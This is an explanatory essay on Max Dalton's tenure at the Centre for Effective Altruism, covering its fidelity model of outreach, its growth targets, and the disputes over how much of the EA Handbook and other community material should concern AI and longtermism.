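# Max Dalton on effective altruism, community building and the turn toward AI

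## What Dalton ran at CEA, and the choice between growth and fidelity

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others, and then acting on the answers. The name also refers to the community of people who do this, some through their careers and some through their donations. Much of their work concerns global health and poverty, the suffering of farmed animals, or risks from new technology, chiefly pandemics and artificial intelligence. Because time and money are limited, effective altruists compare problems to decide which to work on or fund next, a process they call cause prioritisation. Some are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and they often work on AI or pandemics.

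The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, and supports local groups in cities and universities. This work, called community building, brings people into effective altruism (EA) and helps them act on its ideas. A community builder can recruit for one cause, or can promote EA's general principles and leave the choice of cause open, which people in EA call a principles-first approach. CEA took the principles-first approach under Max Dalton. In 2021, it listed community building for single causes, such as AI safety or animal advocacy, among the things it was not focusing on.

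Dalton studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and economics at York before he joined CEA as a researcher. From 2017 he headed its content team, where he led redesigns of EA's main website, the Forum and the EA Handbook, an introductory collection of readings. He became interim Executive Director in January 2019. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing a change of leadership at CEA* (2019) made this public a few weeks later, along with the news that the chief executive, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, was stepping down. The trustees made him permanent that October. Their search committee had asked more than 70 people for names and looked closely at about a dozen, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Max Dalton appointed as CEA's Executive Director* (2019). He resigned in February 2023, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Max Dalton transitioning to an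 advisory role* (2023), dated 16 February. He later co-founded Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Forethought's staff page, *Max Dalton*, lists him as director.

### The fidelity model

By the time Dalton took charge, CEA already had a theory of how to spread its ideas. Kerry Vaughan, then on its staff, set it out in 2017 as the fidelity model. Fidelity is how accurately an idea is passed from one person to another. Ways of spreading a message range from low fidelity, as in the children's game of telephone, where a whispered sentence comes out garbled, to high fidelity, as with a forwarded email, which arrives word for word.

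EA gets distorted more because many channels lack room for the whole idea than because people mishear it. Vaughan's example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. The full argument depends on whether someone else would have done the job just as well, what the person is comparatively good at, and what skills the job builds. It had filled a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis, but one newspaper headline reduced it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

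To judge a channel, Vaughan looked at four components:

- **Breadth:** how many ideas it can carry.
- **Depth:** how much nuance it allows for each idea.
- **Environment:** whether people meet the ideas in a setting where they are ready to change their minds.
- **Feedback:** whether the speaker can adapt the message over time to make it more accurate.

A heated political exchange on Twitter fails on all four. A long face-to-face conversation and a conference of several days with people who know the subject both do well.

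The newspaper stories had reached vastly more people than the philosophy paper, and accuracy alone was no reason to give up that reach. Vaughan found a further reason in a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later led the search that ended in Dalton's appointment. The model describes the public by awareness, which is how much people know about EA's ideas, and inclination, which is how favourably they feel toward those ideas or would feel if they met them. A campaign that raises awareness without raising inclination can win some recruits immediately but, under certain assumptions, reduce the total number who might ever join. Together, the two models suggest that low-fidelity publicity can put off people who might otherwise have joined later. Someone who first hears of EA as a scheme for sending idealists into banking may decide against it before hearing a more accurate account.

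The argument depends on a premise Vaughan stated, that many people would respond well to EA if they understood it. If most people would dislike it anyway, accuracy reduces reach and gains little. Vaughan also worried, with less confidence, about dilution. The term "high-impact cause" might come to mean any problem with some evidence and a plausible remedy, rather than a large, neglected and solvable problem with strong evidence behind it.

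CEA had once sought mass media coverage, but it now turned to books, podcasts, local groups, conferences and building academic credibility. The model ranks channels, but it doesn't specify how much accuracy is worth giving up for a given gain in reach, or how fast a community should grow once it has chosen its channels well.

The main published objection came from a campaigner who had advised politicians on social media and who accepted nearly all of this. The campaigner agreed that books and long conversations should form the backbone of EA's outreach, but denied that CEA should therefore keep off social media, while having more sympathy for caution about the mass media. People will meet some version of EA on social media anyway, the campaigner argued, and without an official account it will be an "almost you" put together by critics or careless admirers. Zachary Robinson, who became CEA's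 chief executive after Dalton, extended the point beyond social media. In its March 2025 strategy, CEA said that EA had under-invested in telling its own story and had let critics define it. Dalton's team had conceded part of this by the end of 2022, when it counted a late start on communications among the year's mistakes. Neither Robinson nor Dalton's team tried to estimate how much goodwill a bolder policy would have earned.

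### Narrowing before growing

Dalton did little to expand CEA in his first two years. It had kept only 53% of its staff in 2018, and its trustees acknowledged that it had not carried out projects as well as they wanted. *CEA's 2019 annual review* gives the goals for 2019 as beginning to narrow the organisation's focus and doing its existing projects well. In *CEA's plans for 2020*, Dalton (2020) continued the narrowing and described CEA's purpose as a community of people acting on "altruistic, impartial, truth-seeking principles". During 2020 CEA closed one grants programme and set up separate leadership for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income. It also began considering whether to do the same for its donation funds. Staff retention reached 94%.

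The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2020 annual review* (2020) reports uneven results for that year. Page views on the Forum rose by 90%. Six online events drew 4,252 people, who made fewer new connections each than people had at in-person conferences. Attendance at local groups fell from about 14,500 to about 12,300, which CEA attributed to the pandemic, although the university groups it was focusing on grew from about 2,000 to about 2,500. Dalton had wanted faster progress on groups. CEA also wrote an introductory series for the Forum but judged it too weak to promote widely.

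CEA's dealings with the press that year followed the fidelity model. It monitored 137 potential media cases, trained four people as spokespeople, and knew of about 78% of interviews in advance. When interviewees feared that a *Washington Post* magazine article would misstate their current views, CEA advised them on how to approach the journalist, who then cut or changed the quotations. Group organisers got a publicity guide that emphasised accuracy and the dangers of publicity. This work was defensive and did little to bring in readers who had never heard of EA.

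CEA instead recruited through universities. In December 2020, *CEA's Plans for 2021* (Dalton, 2020) divided the year's work into recruitment, retention and reducing risks, with the largest share of the budget going to recruitment. Dalton reasoned that students had free time, flexible plans and open minds, and that highly ranked universities held many people who would later have influence. He acknowledged that students take years to have any effect and that their values may drift before they do. CEA would not try to reach mid-career professionals or the very rich.

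The main instrument was the fellowship, a reading and discussion group of about eight weeks that people apply to join. Dalton called it one of the best ways to give students a "high-fidelity introduction", using the term as Vaughan did. At least 184 people finished one over the summer of 2020, and CEA expected about 430 more to do so by the end of the year. Dalton also set numerical targets, several of which concerned people who were already involved. One was to raise the total value that highly engaged members got from CEA's discussion spaces by 30%, and another was to double the hours they spent reading the Forum. The baseline budget was $5.6 million, slightly less than in 2020. It was still undecided whether CEA itself should grow, and Dalton put researching the question on his own list of tasks.

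*CEA's strategy as of 2021* explicitly warned that it described the Centre for Effective Altruism's own focus and did not set a direction for the whole movement.

### A target of 40% a year

Eleven months later, Dalton (2021) reported in *CEA grew a lot in the past year* that CEA had nearly doubled its staff and that its key measures had at least doubled within one to two years. Time spent logged in to the Forum had doubled, the events team was on course to create twice as many new connections as in 2019, and more than 1,000 people had taken online introductory courses. A survey by Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, had persuaded him that groups and conferences worked. He also thought that EA could absorb people faster than in 2018, because more of the core ideas had been written down and more organisations were hiring.

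Dalton wanted more "highly engaged EAs", by which he meant people who care about others impartially, think very carefully about how to help, and take significant action, usually through their careers. CEA set a high bar for the label. It interviewed people or looked for strong evidence that they met it, such as a job at an organisation with exacting standards.

A reader, Nathan Young, asked under the post why the community should not grow even faster. Dalton replied on 6 November 2021 that his best guess was growth of roughly 40% a year in highly engaged EAs, well above earlier estimates. His reason for not going much faster was that some of what makes the community useful, such as the habit of really questioning one's beliefs or a feel for unsettled research areas, is best learned through a kind of apprenticeship: a junior job, a mentor, a run of internships. If newcomers need a couple of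 years before they can train others, the number of teachers limits how many people the community can take in and still pass on its norms. His reason for not going much slower was that some of the problems have deadlines, "maybe in a decade or two", and a slowly growing community would still be too small when they arrived.

Dalton showed no arithmetic, but a simple calculation gives a figure close to his. Suppose every trained member takes one apprentice at a time and each apprenticeship lasts two years. The trained group then doubles every two years, or grows about 41% a year. If only half of the trained members teach, the rate falls to about 22%; if each takes two apprentices, it rises to about 73%. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on how many experienced people agree to teach, which he left out of his reply. Over ten years, a community growing at 40% a year reaches about 29 times its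 original size, compared with about six times at 20%.

Dalton gave a talk called "Help find your dream colleague" at EA Global London in 2021. According to the summary in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of EA Talks*, he urged people absorbed in research, policy or operations to spend some time mentoring younger people, and so build the field they would want to belong to in five years.

Vaughan's concern about fidelity was which channels keep an idea intact. In his reply to Young, Dalton extended that concern to people, asking how many newcomers a community can take in without losing its habits of thought. He accepted that introductory outreach, or brands devoted to effective giving, could grow more quickly. He thought the main obstacles were talent and the ability to coordinate it "without things breaking as we grow", rather than money.

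The growth figures make the evidence for CEA's impact look stronger than it was. Connections and hours online measure activity, and Dalton wrote that CEA was still assessing how far that activity had led people to act. Haydn Belfield, another commenter, proposed choosing at random among applicants near the cut-off for conferences or group funding, then comparing those who got in with those who did not. Others discussed how to do this cheaply. Without a comparison of this kind, CEA could not tell how many of its recruits would have done the same work anyway.

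The number of EA groups then rose by 19% in 2020–21 and by 31% in 2021–22, according to CEA's *Growth and engagement in EA groups*, and university groups roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022. CEA's programme for new university groups mentored 208 organisers in 2022. By the end of that year, Dalton's executive team judged that newcomers were already arriving at or above a healthy rate. It now wanted to make the growth go well rather than speed it up, and acknowledged that this was a change from 2021. The change fits a theory that growth should stay below a certain rate. CEA's programmes were only part of the cause of the growth. Robinson later attributed the rapid growth after 2021 to money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and to the fame of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

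Some readers told Dalton that the Forum had got worse. He answered that quality was about constant, judging by each year's top posts, but that good posts had become harder to find among so many. When he left, Dalton reported in *Transitioning to an advisory role* (2023) that people were making five times as many new connections at events as in 2019 and spending ten times as much time on the Forum.

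### Growth after Dalton

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) appointed Ben West as Dalton's interim successor in April 2023 and announced Robinson as the next chief executive that December. Robinson kept CEA's principles-first approach, although the board had been open to other directions, and in 2024 he deliberately chose not to prioritize growth. CEA cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, and hired more than 20 people.

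The Centre for Effective Altruism's March 2025 strategy reversed the priority and made growth the "cornerstone" for 2025 and 2026. Robinson argued that growth would lead more people to put EA's principles into practice, and that a growing membership would show funders and the public that EA had recovered from FTX. He ruled out growth at any cost and named scandals and damage to the community's culture among the dangers.

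For 2025, CEA aimed for 7.5–10% growth at each level of engagement. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported 20–25%.

| Level of engagement | 2024 | 2025 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 | 25% |
| Actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| Committing to impact | 3,900 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Actualising impact | about 2,250 | about 2,700 | 20% |

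Like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%, and CEA did not lower the bar for admission to EA Global. The lowest level is loosely defined and includes anybody who viewed three pages of EA's main website or clicked a link in the newsletter. The highest counts people who had used CEA's programmes in the previous three years and now held a job that CEA rated as high-impact. Li and colleagues do not claim that CEA caused those careers. These rates are also not comparable with Dalton's 40%, which referred to highly engaged people across the whole community, not to users of CEA's programmes. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) gives a target of 10–15% for 2026, while CEA prepares for a larger step from 2027.

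In May 2026 a former manager of CEA's Community Building Grants, which pay people to organise local groups, criticised the strategy on principles-first grounds. The former manager argued that growth is good only if the community people join still treats "How can I do the most good?" as an open question. CEA thinks in terms of a funnel from curiosity to a high-impact job. But if organisers succeed when members take jobs that CEA already approves of, the question is already settled. People who share the principles but doubt the usual conclusions feel less welcome and gradually leave. Recruitment speeds up this sorting because people who already agree are easier to engage.

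The best evidence for this comes from the critic's own programme during Dalton's years. CEA judged the grants largely by case studies of members. In the 2020 review, it surveyed 145 people from ten groups and found 86 who had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA. It rated the group's influence as weak in 64 of those cases, moderate in 19 and strong in three. The former manager now thinks this method was a mistake, because organisers' funding could depend on the career choices of people they advised. Dalton had seen some of this danger. His plans for 2021 had CEA stay "relatively agnostic" about which careers people took, so long as they understood the ideas, but organisers could still have a financial incentive to influence those choices.

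The rest of the case is more impressionistic. It relies on long-standing members the critic knows who no longer attend groups or post on the Forum, and on a Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology. CEA's figures are not good evidence against it, because attendance and satisfaction would be much the same in a community that had stopped asking questions. Dalton also worried in 2021 that the community would lose its habit of questioning, but he thought the danger was growing too fast, so he proposed a growth rate. His former colleague thinks the problem is the funnel, which would steer people in the same way whether the community grew by 10% or 40% a year.

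## The 2018 EA Handbook and its space for AI

Ryan Carey edited the first EA Handbook in 2015, and by 2018 Dalton thought the community had learned enough to need a new one. He and Stefan Schubert chose the pieces for the *Effective Altruism Handbook* (Dalton and Schubert, 2018), which consists mostly of conference talks, with some essays. Dalton released it on 2 May and wrote in *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* (2018) that he hoped it would become a reference point for newcomers and something local groups could share with their members. CEA published it only online because it worried that printing what was still a collection of talks and articles might damage EA's brand.

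The first comments on the EA Forum concerned typos and formatting. A more serious argument had begun on Facebook, and on 4 May a commenter brought it to the Forum. By page count, AI filled 45.7% of the part of the book about causes. Catherine Low had pointed out that more than half of the article on global poverty, and more than half of the one on animals, was about reasons not to choose that cause, and much of that space went to the far future of humanity. The commenter thought readers would conclude that the community agreed that AI risk was the most important problem. The commenter also thought that CEA was entitled to strong views about causes but not to present them as the community's, and that "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism" would have been a better title.

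One reader praised the book as representative of EA's current priorities. Another answered that CEA was "smuggling" its opinion of what those priorities should be into a description of what they were.

### Whose priorities?

The commenter who had counted the pages cited the EA Survey, a poll of the community. AI was the top cause for 16% of respondents. Among those who worked full-time at a non-profit, a rough stand-in for the most committed, 44.22% put poverty first, 11.26% AI and 6.46% animal welfare. On these figures, the Handbook gave AI roughly three or four times its share. The commenter admitted to a bias toward the survey and saw a case for giving more weight to people who work on EA full-time. A poll of first choices is also a poor guide to page counts, since someone who ranks poverty first may still want newcomers to read a lot about AI.

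The next day another commenter replied that working at a non-profit is different from working at an EA organisation, and counted the staff of the 17 organisations that had posted updates in recent issues of the EA newsletter. The commenter left out advisers, founders, volunteers, freelancers and interns, and assigned everyone at an organisation to its main cause. Of the 189 staff counted, 124 (66%) worked at eleven organisations focused on the far future, 42 (22%) at three focused on global poverty, and 23 (12%) at three focused on animals.

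The commenter had no separate figure for AI but believed that it accounted for most of the far-future work and that giving it 45% of the pages would therefore not be wildly out of proportion. For AI to reach 45.7% of the 189, about seven in ten of the far-future staff (86 of 124) would have to work on it, which is more than a bare majority.

Other readers objected to the choice of organisations. Someone who works on poverty to do the most good may well join a development charity or a government department, and Oxfam has no reason to send updates to the EA newsletter. The count also omitted several animal groups, including Sentience Politics, which had posted updates in 2016 and 2017, and the Good Food Institute, which describes itself as founded on EA principles. Nobody gave staff numbers for these groups. If they had hypothetically employed 50 people between them, the far-future share would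 have fallen to 52%, and with 59 people it would have been exactly half. The person who made the count expected a large margin of error, but not one large enough to change the result.

How people are categorized matters as much as who is on the list. One commenter warned against comparing the two sets of numbers directly, because the survey had separate categories for rationality and for "meta" work, which supports EA as a whole. The count put CEA, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) under the far future. If those 33 people are counted separately, the far future no longer has a majority, even if no one is added to the list.

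| Who is counted | Far future | Global poverty | Animals | Meta and rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original count (189 people) | 124 (66%) | 42 (22%) | 23 (12%) | none |
| 50 more animal-welfare staff, hypothetical (239) | 124 (52%) | 42 (18%) | 73 (31%) | none |
| CEA, 80,000 Hours and CFAR counted separately (189) | 91 (48%) | 42 (22%) | 23 (12%) | 33 (17%) |

The count is also somewhat circular, because CEA produced the newsletter that determined which organisations counted, and 15 of the 189 people worked for CEA. The person who did the count thought the most involved people leaned toward AI because they had better access to the arguments, and that the arguments did favour AI. Later that year, Joey Savoie suggested a different mechanism in *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* (Savoie, 2018). When EA Global offers little on poverty, people who work on poverty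 stop going, and a survey of those who remain then finds strong support for other causes. Both explanations could be true, and a headcount can't distinguish between them.

The count's author doubted that it should determine how the Handbook's pages were divided, and was unsure how much representation should guide the choice of content at all. On that reading, the count supports only the modest claim that the book was not far out of line with one group of insiders.

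CEA had no settled answer either. Writing for CEA later in 2018, Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe said they were unsure whom its work should represent. Following everyone who identifies with EA might mean covering problems that experts consider unimportant, while following community leaders might mean ignoring what most members care about. They expected a hybrid to work best but could not specify one. A reader who signed as Sam replied that CEA did not need an exact number. Sam thought the Handbook should cover enough causes that the broader community does not feel misrepresented, but not so many that CEA's staff feel misrepresented, and that both groups should be comfortable handing it to a friend.

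### Dalton's replies

On 4 May Dalton copied his answers from Facebook to the Forum. He apologised for how the book had come across, denied that CEA meant to push AI safety as the only thing to work on, and defended several of his choices. A few hours later a commenter, whom Dalton addressed as Evan, used CEA's own fidelity model to criticise CEA. Evan wrote that the Handbook's critics believed they were the ones protecting EA's message from CEA.

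Dalton had included several articles on AI partly because he thought AI risk was a more unusual cause than global health or animal welfare and easier to misinterpret, so readers needed more background and nuance. This is Vaughan's point about depth, and it is a fair reason to explain AI at length. But newcomers also learn from a handbook how much importance effective altruists attach to each cause, and someone who finds three articles on AI can't tell that the editors gave it more space because it is hard to explain. The extra pages could therefore describe AI more accurately while giving readers a less accurate picture of EA's priorities.

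Dalton gave another reason besides difficulty when a reader asked how CEA had chosen the causes. He answered that prioritising always involves contentious decisions, and that CEA's best guess was to focus on a variety of attempts to improve the long-term future. He said this explained the decisions in the Handbook, and the critics had inferred much the same from the page count.

He thought readers had misunderstood the purpose of the poverty and animal articles. CEA had commissioned them at the same time as an article on the long-term future, and all three covered the case for the cause, common concerns about it, and reasons not to choose it. He wanted to show how many assumptions lie behind a decision to focus on any cause. The versions now online, which CEA has since updated, fit that aim to varying degrees. Among its reasons to choose another cause, *Cause profile animal welfare* (Whittlestone,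 2017) gives the most space to the moral comparison between animals and humans, and less to the long-run future.

The poverty article is more open to the critics' charge. *Cause profile global health and development* gives more space to the long-term future than to any other reason for choosing a different cause. It introduces person-affecting views, on which human extinction is bad for the people who die but does no further harm, because nobody is harmed by never coming into existence. It then goes beyond exposing an assumption and begins to defend one, presenting an argument against those views and giving reasons for optimism about shaping the distant future.

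The shared structure also applied only to those three articles. The more specific pieces on AI, biosecurity and government were mostly talks from EA Global, and Dalton acknowledged that they followed a different pattern. Newcomers were therefore sure to see a list of reasons against working on poverty, but might not see one against working on AI.

Evan proposed that CEA leave out conclusions that diverged from the community's and edit the book as a compromise among several organisations. Dalton agreed on 7 May to consult them, and called his failure to do so earlier "clearly a mistake". He expected any compromise to leave some people unhappy, because different groups favour different presentations of EA. He also worried that democracy was badly suited to editorial decisions and that EA's "electorate" was ill-defined.

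The dispute over the survey and the staff count supports his point about the electorate. His worry about democracy is less relevant, because Evan had proposed a compromise between organisations, and another critic explicitly ruled out giving every self-identified effective altruist a vote. That critic wanted CEA to treat the Handbook as a draft until it had wide feedback, and to consult organisations such as GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Animal Charity Evaluators. An editor can seek that feedback and still make the final decisions. A commenter in the thread accepted this arrangement after Dalton offered it.

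Savoie later suggested a rule that would not require an electorate. Anything branded as representing EA would give at least 20% of its content to each of three causes (existential risk, animals and poverty) and would not clearly favour one organisation or approach. Existential risk could still fill 60% of a handbook, so the rule might have allowed 45.7% for AI, though the slant of the poverty article might have broken the requirement not to favour one approach. Savoie recognised that the ratios would be hard to calculate and would change as new causes were added. A 20% minimum for each cause would be impossible with six causes.

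If a full compromise failed, Dalton preferred to publish a book under CEA's name that incorporated most of the feedback. He thought this would be cooperative and would avoid harming the fidelity of EA's message. This is his best answer to Evan, because a book that is openly CEA's can present CEA's views accurately, while a text negotiated among several organisations may not accurately express anyone's. But readers would need to understand that the book represents only CEA, and a newcomer could easily assume that the Centre for Effective Altruism speaks for effective altruism as a whole.

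Dalton had come to this option reluctantly. On 4 May he argued that the title was not a big change, because CEA had also selected the 2015 edition, and he hoped to keep "EA Handbook" in the name if he could address most of the concerns. Evan raised a practical objection to CEA acting alone, saying it could not convey the message faithfully if the rest of the movement refused to cooperate.

The two sides also disagreed about what the Handbook should be faithful to. Vaughan's model assumes that people agree on what the idea is. Dalton had edited the Handbook around CEA's best guess about what matters most. His critics wanted it to match what effective altruists believed and worked on, and by that standard even a careful, nuanced account of CEA's view could be a distortion.

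### What Dalton and CEA changed

In a reply to Savoie, Dalton apologised and said he should have consulted more widely before releasing the Handbook, made clearer that CEA had selected and produced it, and included more engaging content on global poverty and animal welfare. He had already explained the last mistake in comments under *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook*, where he said the book grew out of a series for EA's main website and so contained only pieces that CEA had produced or that came from its events. He regretted not reconsidering the selection when he turned the series into a book, since he could then have looked at outside work.

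Dalton revised the contents on 23 May, and CEA edited the book to make its own role clearer. He then planned four additions:

- the Sentience Institute's summaries of foundational questions about helping animals
- David Roodman's research for GiveWell on the "worm wars", a dispute over the evidence for deworming programmes
- 80,000 Hours' framework for comparing problems
- a forthcoming 80,000 Hours article on how a community can coordinate and divide its people among causes

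The first two would have added some of the stronger material on animals and poverty that the book lacked. The article on coordination was a response to a separate complaint that the book said too little about comparative advantage. Dalton had replied that two of the talks mentioned it but agreed that he could have emphasised it more. The additions would have reduced AI's share of the book without removing any pages on it. CEA later put the new edition aside because of a leadership transition and the launch of a new Forum, and would not commit to a release date.

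CEA eventually included the episode in *Mistakes we've made*, a public list it last updated in January 2024. CEA says there that it presented the Handbook as a guide to EA thinking in general, when the book reflected what some CEA staff believed. The Handbook contained little about why many effective altruists prioritise global health and animals, and some members felt that CEA was dismissive of the causes they valued. CEA now thinks it should have either changed the content or made clear what it was meant to represent. Dalton had considered the same two remedies in May 2018, and the second would have allowed every page on AI to stay.

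## How much of EA's material should concern the long-term future

Four years after the argument over the Handbook, the same complaint returned on a larger scale. *EA is more than longtermism*, an EA Forum post dated 3 May 2022, argued against the claim that effective altruism was now concerned only with the far future. It examined grants by Open Philanthropy, which supplied around 60% of the movement's spending in 2021. Global health and development still received the most money, though AI was a closer second than before.

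Several readers thought grant totals were the wrong measure. One listed what EA's central organisations had taught and rewarded. From late 2017 to early 2021, EA's main website had at least three articles on AI or other longtermist causes, one on animals and none on global poverty. In the first round of EA Grants, a CEA programme, longtermist projects received about 16 times as much as poverty and animal projects combined. That ratio excludes the two-thirds of the money that went to community infrastructure. CEA had also judged its Community Building Grants mainly by how many group members reached the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas. It based its choice of suitable roles on the career paths that 80,000 Hours recommended, most of which were longtermist. The reader's list also included the second edition of the Handbook.

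Replying as Executive Director, Dalton wrote that he had personally caused several of these mistakes and was sorry. He dated them to 2017 and 2018 and said that CEA had since changed the grant criteria, closed EA Grants and replaced the Handbook. He said the website had kept its old design until 2021 mostly because CEA lacked the staff time to update it. He then described how he thought CEA should treat causes.

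### Dalton's argument

Dalton started from CEA's principles-first approach, which holds that CEA should not judge its programmes by how many people they move into AI safety. He said CEA had been careful not to "bake cause area preferences into our metrics" and looked instead at whether people were thinking carefully and open-mindedly about how to help others the most. By that measure, a student group would count as a success if its members thought hard and all chose to work on malaria.

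Neutral metrics do not settle what goes into a handbook or a conference programme, where space is limited and any division of it favours some causes over others. There, Dalton wanted CEA to "represent the range of expert views on cause prioritization". He admitted that the data were not amazing, but his best guess was that expert views leaned "maybe 70-80%" toward work motivated by longtermism or aimed at existential risk (threats such as extinction that would destroy humanity's long-term potential). In a further comment he said CEA was aiming for roughly that share. It was not trying to give every cause equal weight or to represent everyone who fills out the EA Survey.

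Dalton's 70–80% figure includes people who aren't longtermists. Many people want to prevent an AI catastrophe or a pandemic for the sake of people alive today, and one commenter ranked AI first regardless of their view of longtermism. An expert could therefore fall within the 70–80% and still reject the claim that the far future matters most.

He also thought that some of CEA's errors were only in how it branded a project. The first round of EA Grants had helped pay for LessWrong 2.0, a rebuilt discussion site about rationality. Dalton thought this was a good grant that should have been made under another brand, because calling something "EA" brings "a higher standard of representativeness". The critic who had made the list offered a later example, the "Leader's Forum" that CEA held in late 2019, which Dalton himself had described as "some people who CEA staff think it would be useful to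 get together".

Relabelling is a fair remedy if the complaint is that CEA misdescribed the movement. It does less for someone whose complaint is about resources, because EA Grants would have given poverty projects just as little money under a different name.

### Ideas or a community?

In 2018, Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe had been unsure whom CEA should represent, and Dalton's argument gives an answer. If effective altruism is a set of ideas, its members' opinions are evidence about where those ideas lead, and the opinions of people who have spent longer on the question are better evidence. But if it is a community, members have some claim to see their own work in its Handbook, whatever their reasons for choosing that work. Dalton mostly took the first view, but his point about labels depends on the second. A book called the EA Handbook needs to be representative because readers will take it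 as a picture of effective altruists, few of whom are experts in comparing causes.

Survey results posted under *EA is more than longtermism* indicate that an editor would choose different material depending on whether they followed the whole sample or only the most engaged respondents. Among the less engaged half, causes that help people and animals in the near term were much more popular than longtermist ones. The two were about equally popular among people who had, for example, attended EA Global or organised a meetup. The most engaged group, made up roughly of group leaders and staff at EA organisations, strongly favoured longtermist causes, but on average still put near-term causes around the middle of the scale, as deserving significant resources.

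The debate continued after Dalton left. Robinson (2024), in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, wrote that he saw the community as CEA's team, not its customers. One commenter answered that CEA should change its name if it would not serve the community. Ben West, who had left CEA by then, pointed out that CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism, "not the Center for Effective Altruists".

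Habryka, a commenter who had helped found EA Global, replied that CEA has much of its power because people see it as the community's representative, and that they grant this power on the condition that CEA acts on their behalf. This argument is harder for Dalton to answer than a demand for equal space, because even if CEA is right about AI, it could still be using authority that people gave it for another purpose.

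### Who counts as an expert?

Dalton wanted somebody to survey everyone who had spent more than a year thinking about cause prioritisation "with a scope-sensitive and open-minded lens", while avoiding the surveyor's personal networks. Linch, a strongly longtermist commenter, doubted that the answers would mean much. Linch argued that people who spend years comparing causes are likely to overrate how hard the comparison is and how exotic the right answer will be. The survey would also under-represent thoughtful people who heard of EA in 2013 and went straight into earning money for global poverty charities. Linch compared this with learning that philosophers of religion believe in God more often than other philosophers, which Linch thought should change nobody's mind about God.

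The survey's entry conditions also bias its results. They require scope sensitivity, which means considering it much more important to save a thousand lives than to save ten. The long-term future may contain far more lives than the present, and someone who gives little weight to such numbers would not qualify. CEA can defend the condition because it counts scope sensitivity among EA's core principles, but it could not learn from the survey how people who reject that principle would divide the pages.

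Another commenter shared Savoie's worry about who leaves, and added that people who reject EA's usual answers can work on poverty or animal welfare outside EA, while working on the long-term future outside it is much harder. As such people left, the remaining experts would agree with each other more every year, even if nobody changed their mind.

The EA Survey partly supports this worry. In 2015, respondents leaned toward near-term causes however long they had been involved. By 2018–2020, people who had been in EA longer were more longtermist, which is the pattern we would expect if less longtermist members had left. But the analyst who posted the figures said that many individuals do change their priorities, mostly in a longtermist direction. Newcomers had also become much more favourable to longtermism, and departures explain this less easily because people in their first year have had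 little time to leave. EA may have begun to recruit different people. If so, the critic's list matters again, since the website and the Handbook helped determine whom EA attracted. The critic also drew this conclusion, and accepted that it made a poll of the whole community suspect too.

Hiring can distort a count of experts even if nobody leaves. The commenter who raised the problem of departures gave the example of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. If it hired 100 more people, and would realistically hire only people with a certain worldview, polling them would be like checking the news in several copies of the same newspaper.

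Suppose 20 of 40 experts favour the long-term future and 20 favour near-term causes. An institute then hires 40 more people who already share its longtermist view. Now 60 of the 80 experts, or 75%, are longtermists, which is in the middle of Dalton's range, even though nobody has found a new argument or changed their mind. If the institute lost its funding and its recruits left the field, the longtermist share would fall back to 50%. A surveyor could reduce the problem by counting each institute once, or by asking people what they believed before they were hired, but the survey would still miss those who had left.

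Dalton accepted much of this. He agreed that selection biases of all sorts would affect the project and called the methodology "a minefield". He also acknowledged he had been assuming that ethics is hard, and asked to hear from anyone who thought cause prioritisation was easy. He wrote that CEA could not avoid the problem just by deferring to others, because somebody always has to choose the experts or the method. He still preferred an imperfect survey to his staff's best guess, since most of them had not engaged deeply with all the arguments. He had tried a couple of times to commission a survey, without success, and he offered advice and probably help with funding to anyone who would take it on.

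This is a reasonable case for running the survey, but it does little to support the 70–80% figure. Without the survey, that figure was CEA's own director's guess at what experts would say, and his personal networks could have biased it in the way he wanted the survey to avoid.

Some readers objected that they had not seen the figure before. One asked Dalton to publish the shares for the other causes, with reasons, in a separate post. This reader thought CEA's decisions about causes were the closest thing the community had to a parliament and so needed to be open to criticism. The critic with the list pointed to the first sentence of CEA's strategy page, which mentioned global poverty, factory farming and existential risk side by side and gave readers no way to work out a split of 70–80%.

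### The third edition of the Handbook

CEA had by now replaced the second edition with a third, which the critic argued had the same fault. CEA again presented the book as a guide to EA in general while tilting it toward the long-term future, and no longer told readers that CEA had chosen the contents and that others might disagree. Michael Plant, a philosopher, made a related complaint about the introductory fellowship, whose curriculum was the basis for the new Handbook. Three of its five sections on causes dealt with longtermism, and he could find no criticism of longtermism in any week. He recalled Aaron Gertler, then at CEA, telling him that people who were not longtermists had contributed little or nothing to the curriculum.

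Dalton remembered the consultation differently. He believed CEA had checked the material with some non-longtermists, including earlier critics, and he promised to show them the next update. He defended the title on the grounds that the book aimed to represent expert opinion, encouraged readers to form their own views, and had drawn on suggestions from the community.

Gertler, who had turned the curriculum into the Handbook, gave a fuller defence. The two had never been identical, he said. He had written to four people from the global development and animal welfare communities, and two of them, including Plant, had sent useful comments. He divided the book into eight parts:

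- three with a near-term focus, on the effectiveness mindset, differences in impact, and expanding compassion
- four with a longtermist tilt, on longtermism, existential risk, emerging technologies, and careers
- one neutral part, made up of criticisms

He accepted that the required reading covered AI and pandemics in more detail than poverty or animals. He called this a real imbalance, but a minor one compared with 2018's. The 2018 version had spent a large part of its only essay on global health telling readers why they might choose something else, and the new book did not do this.

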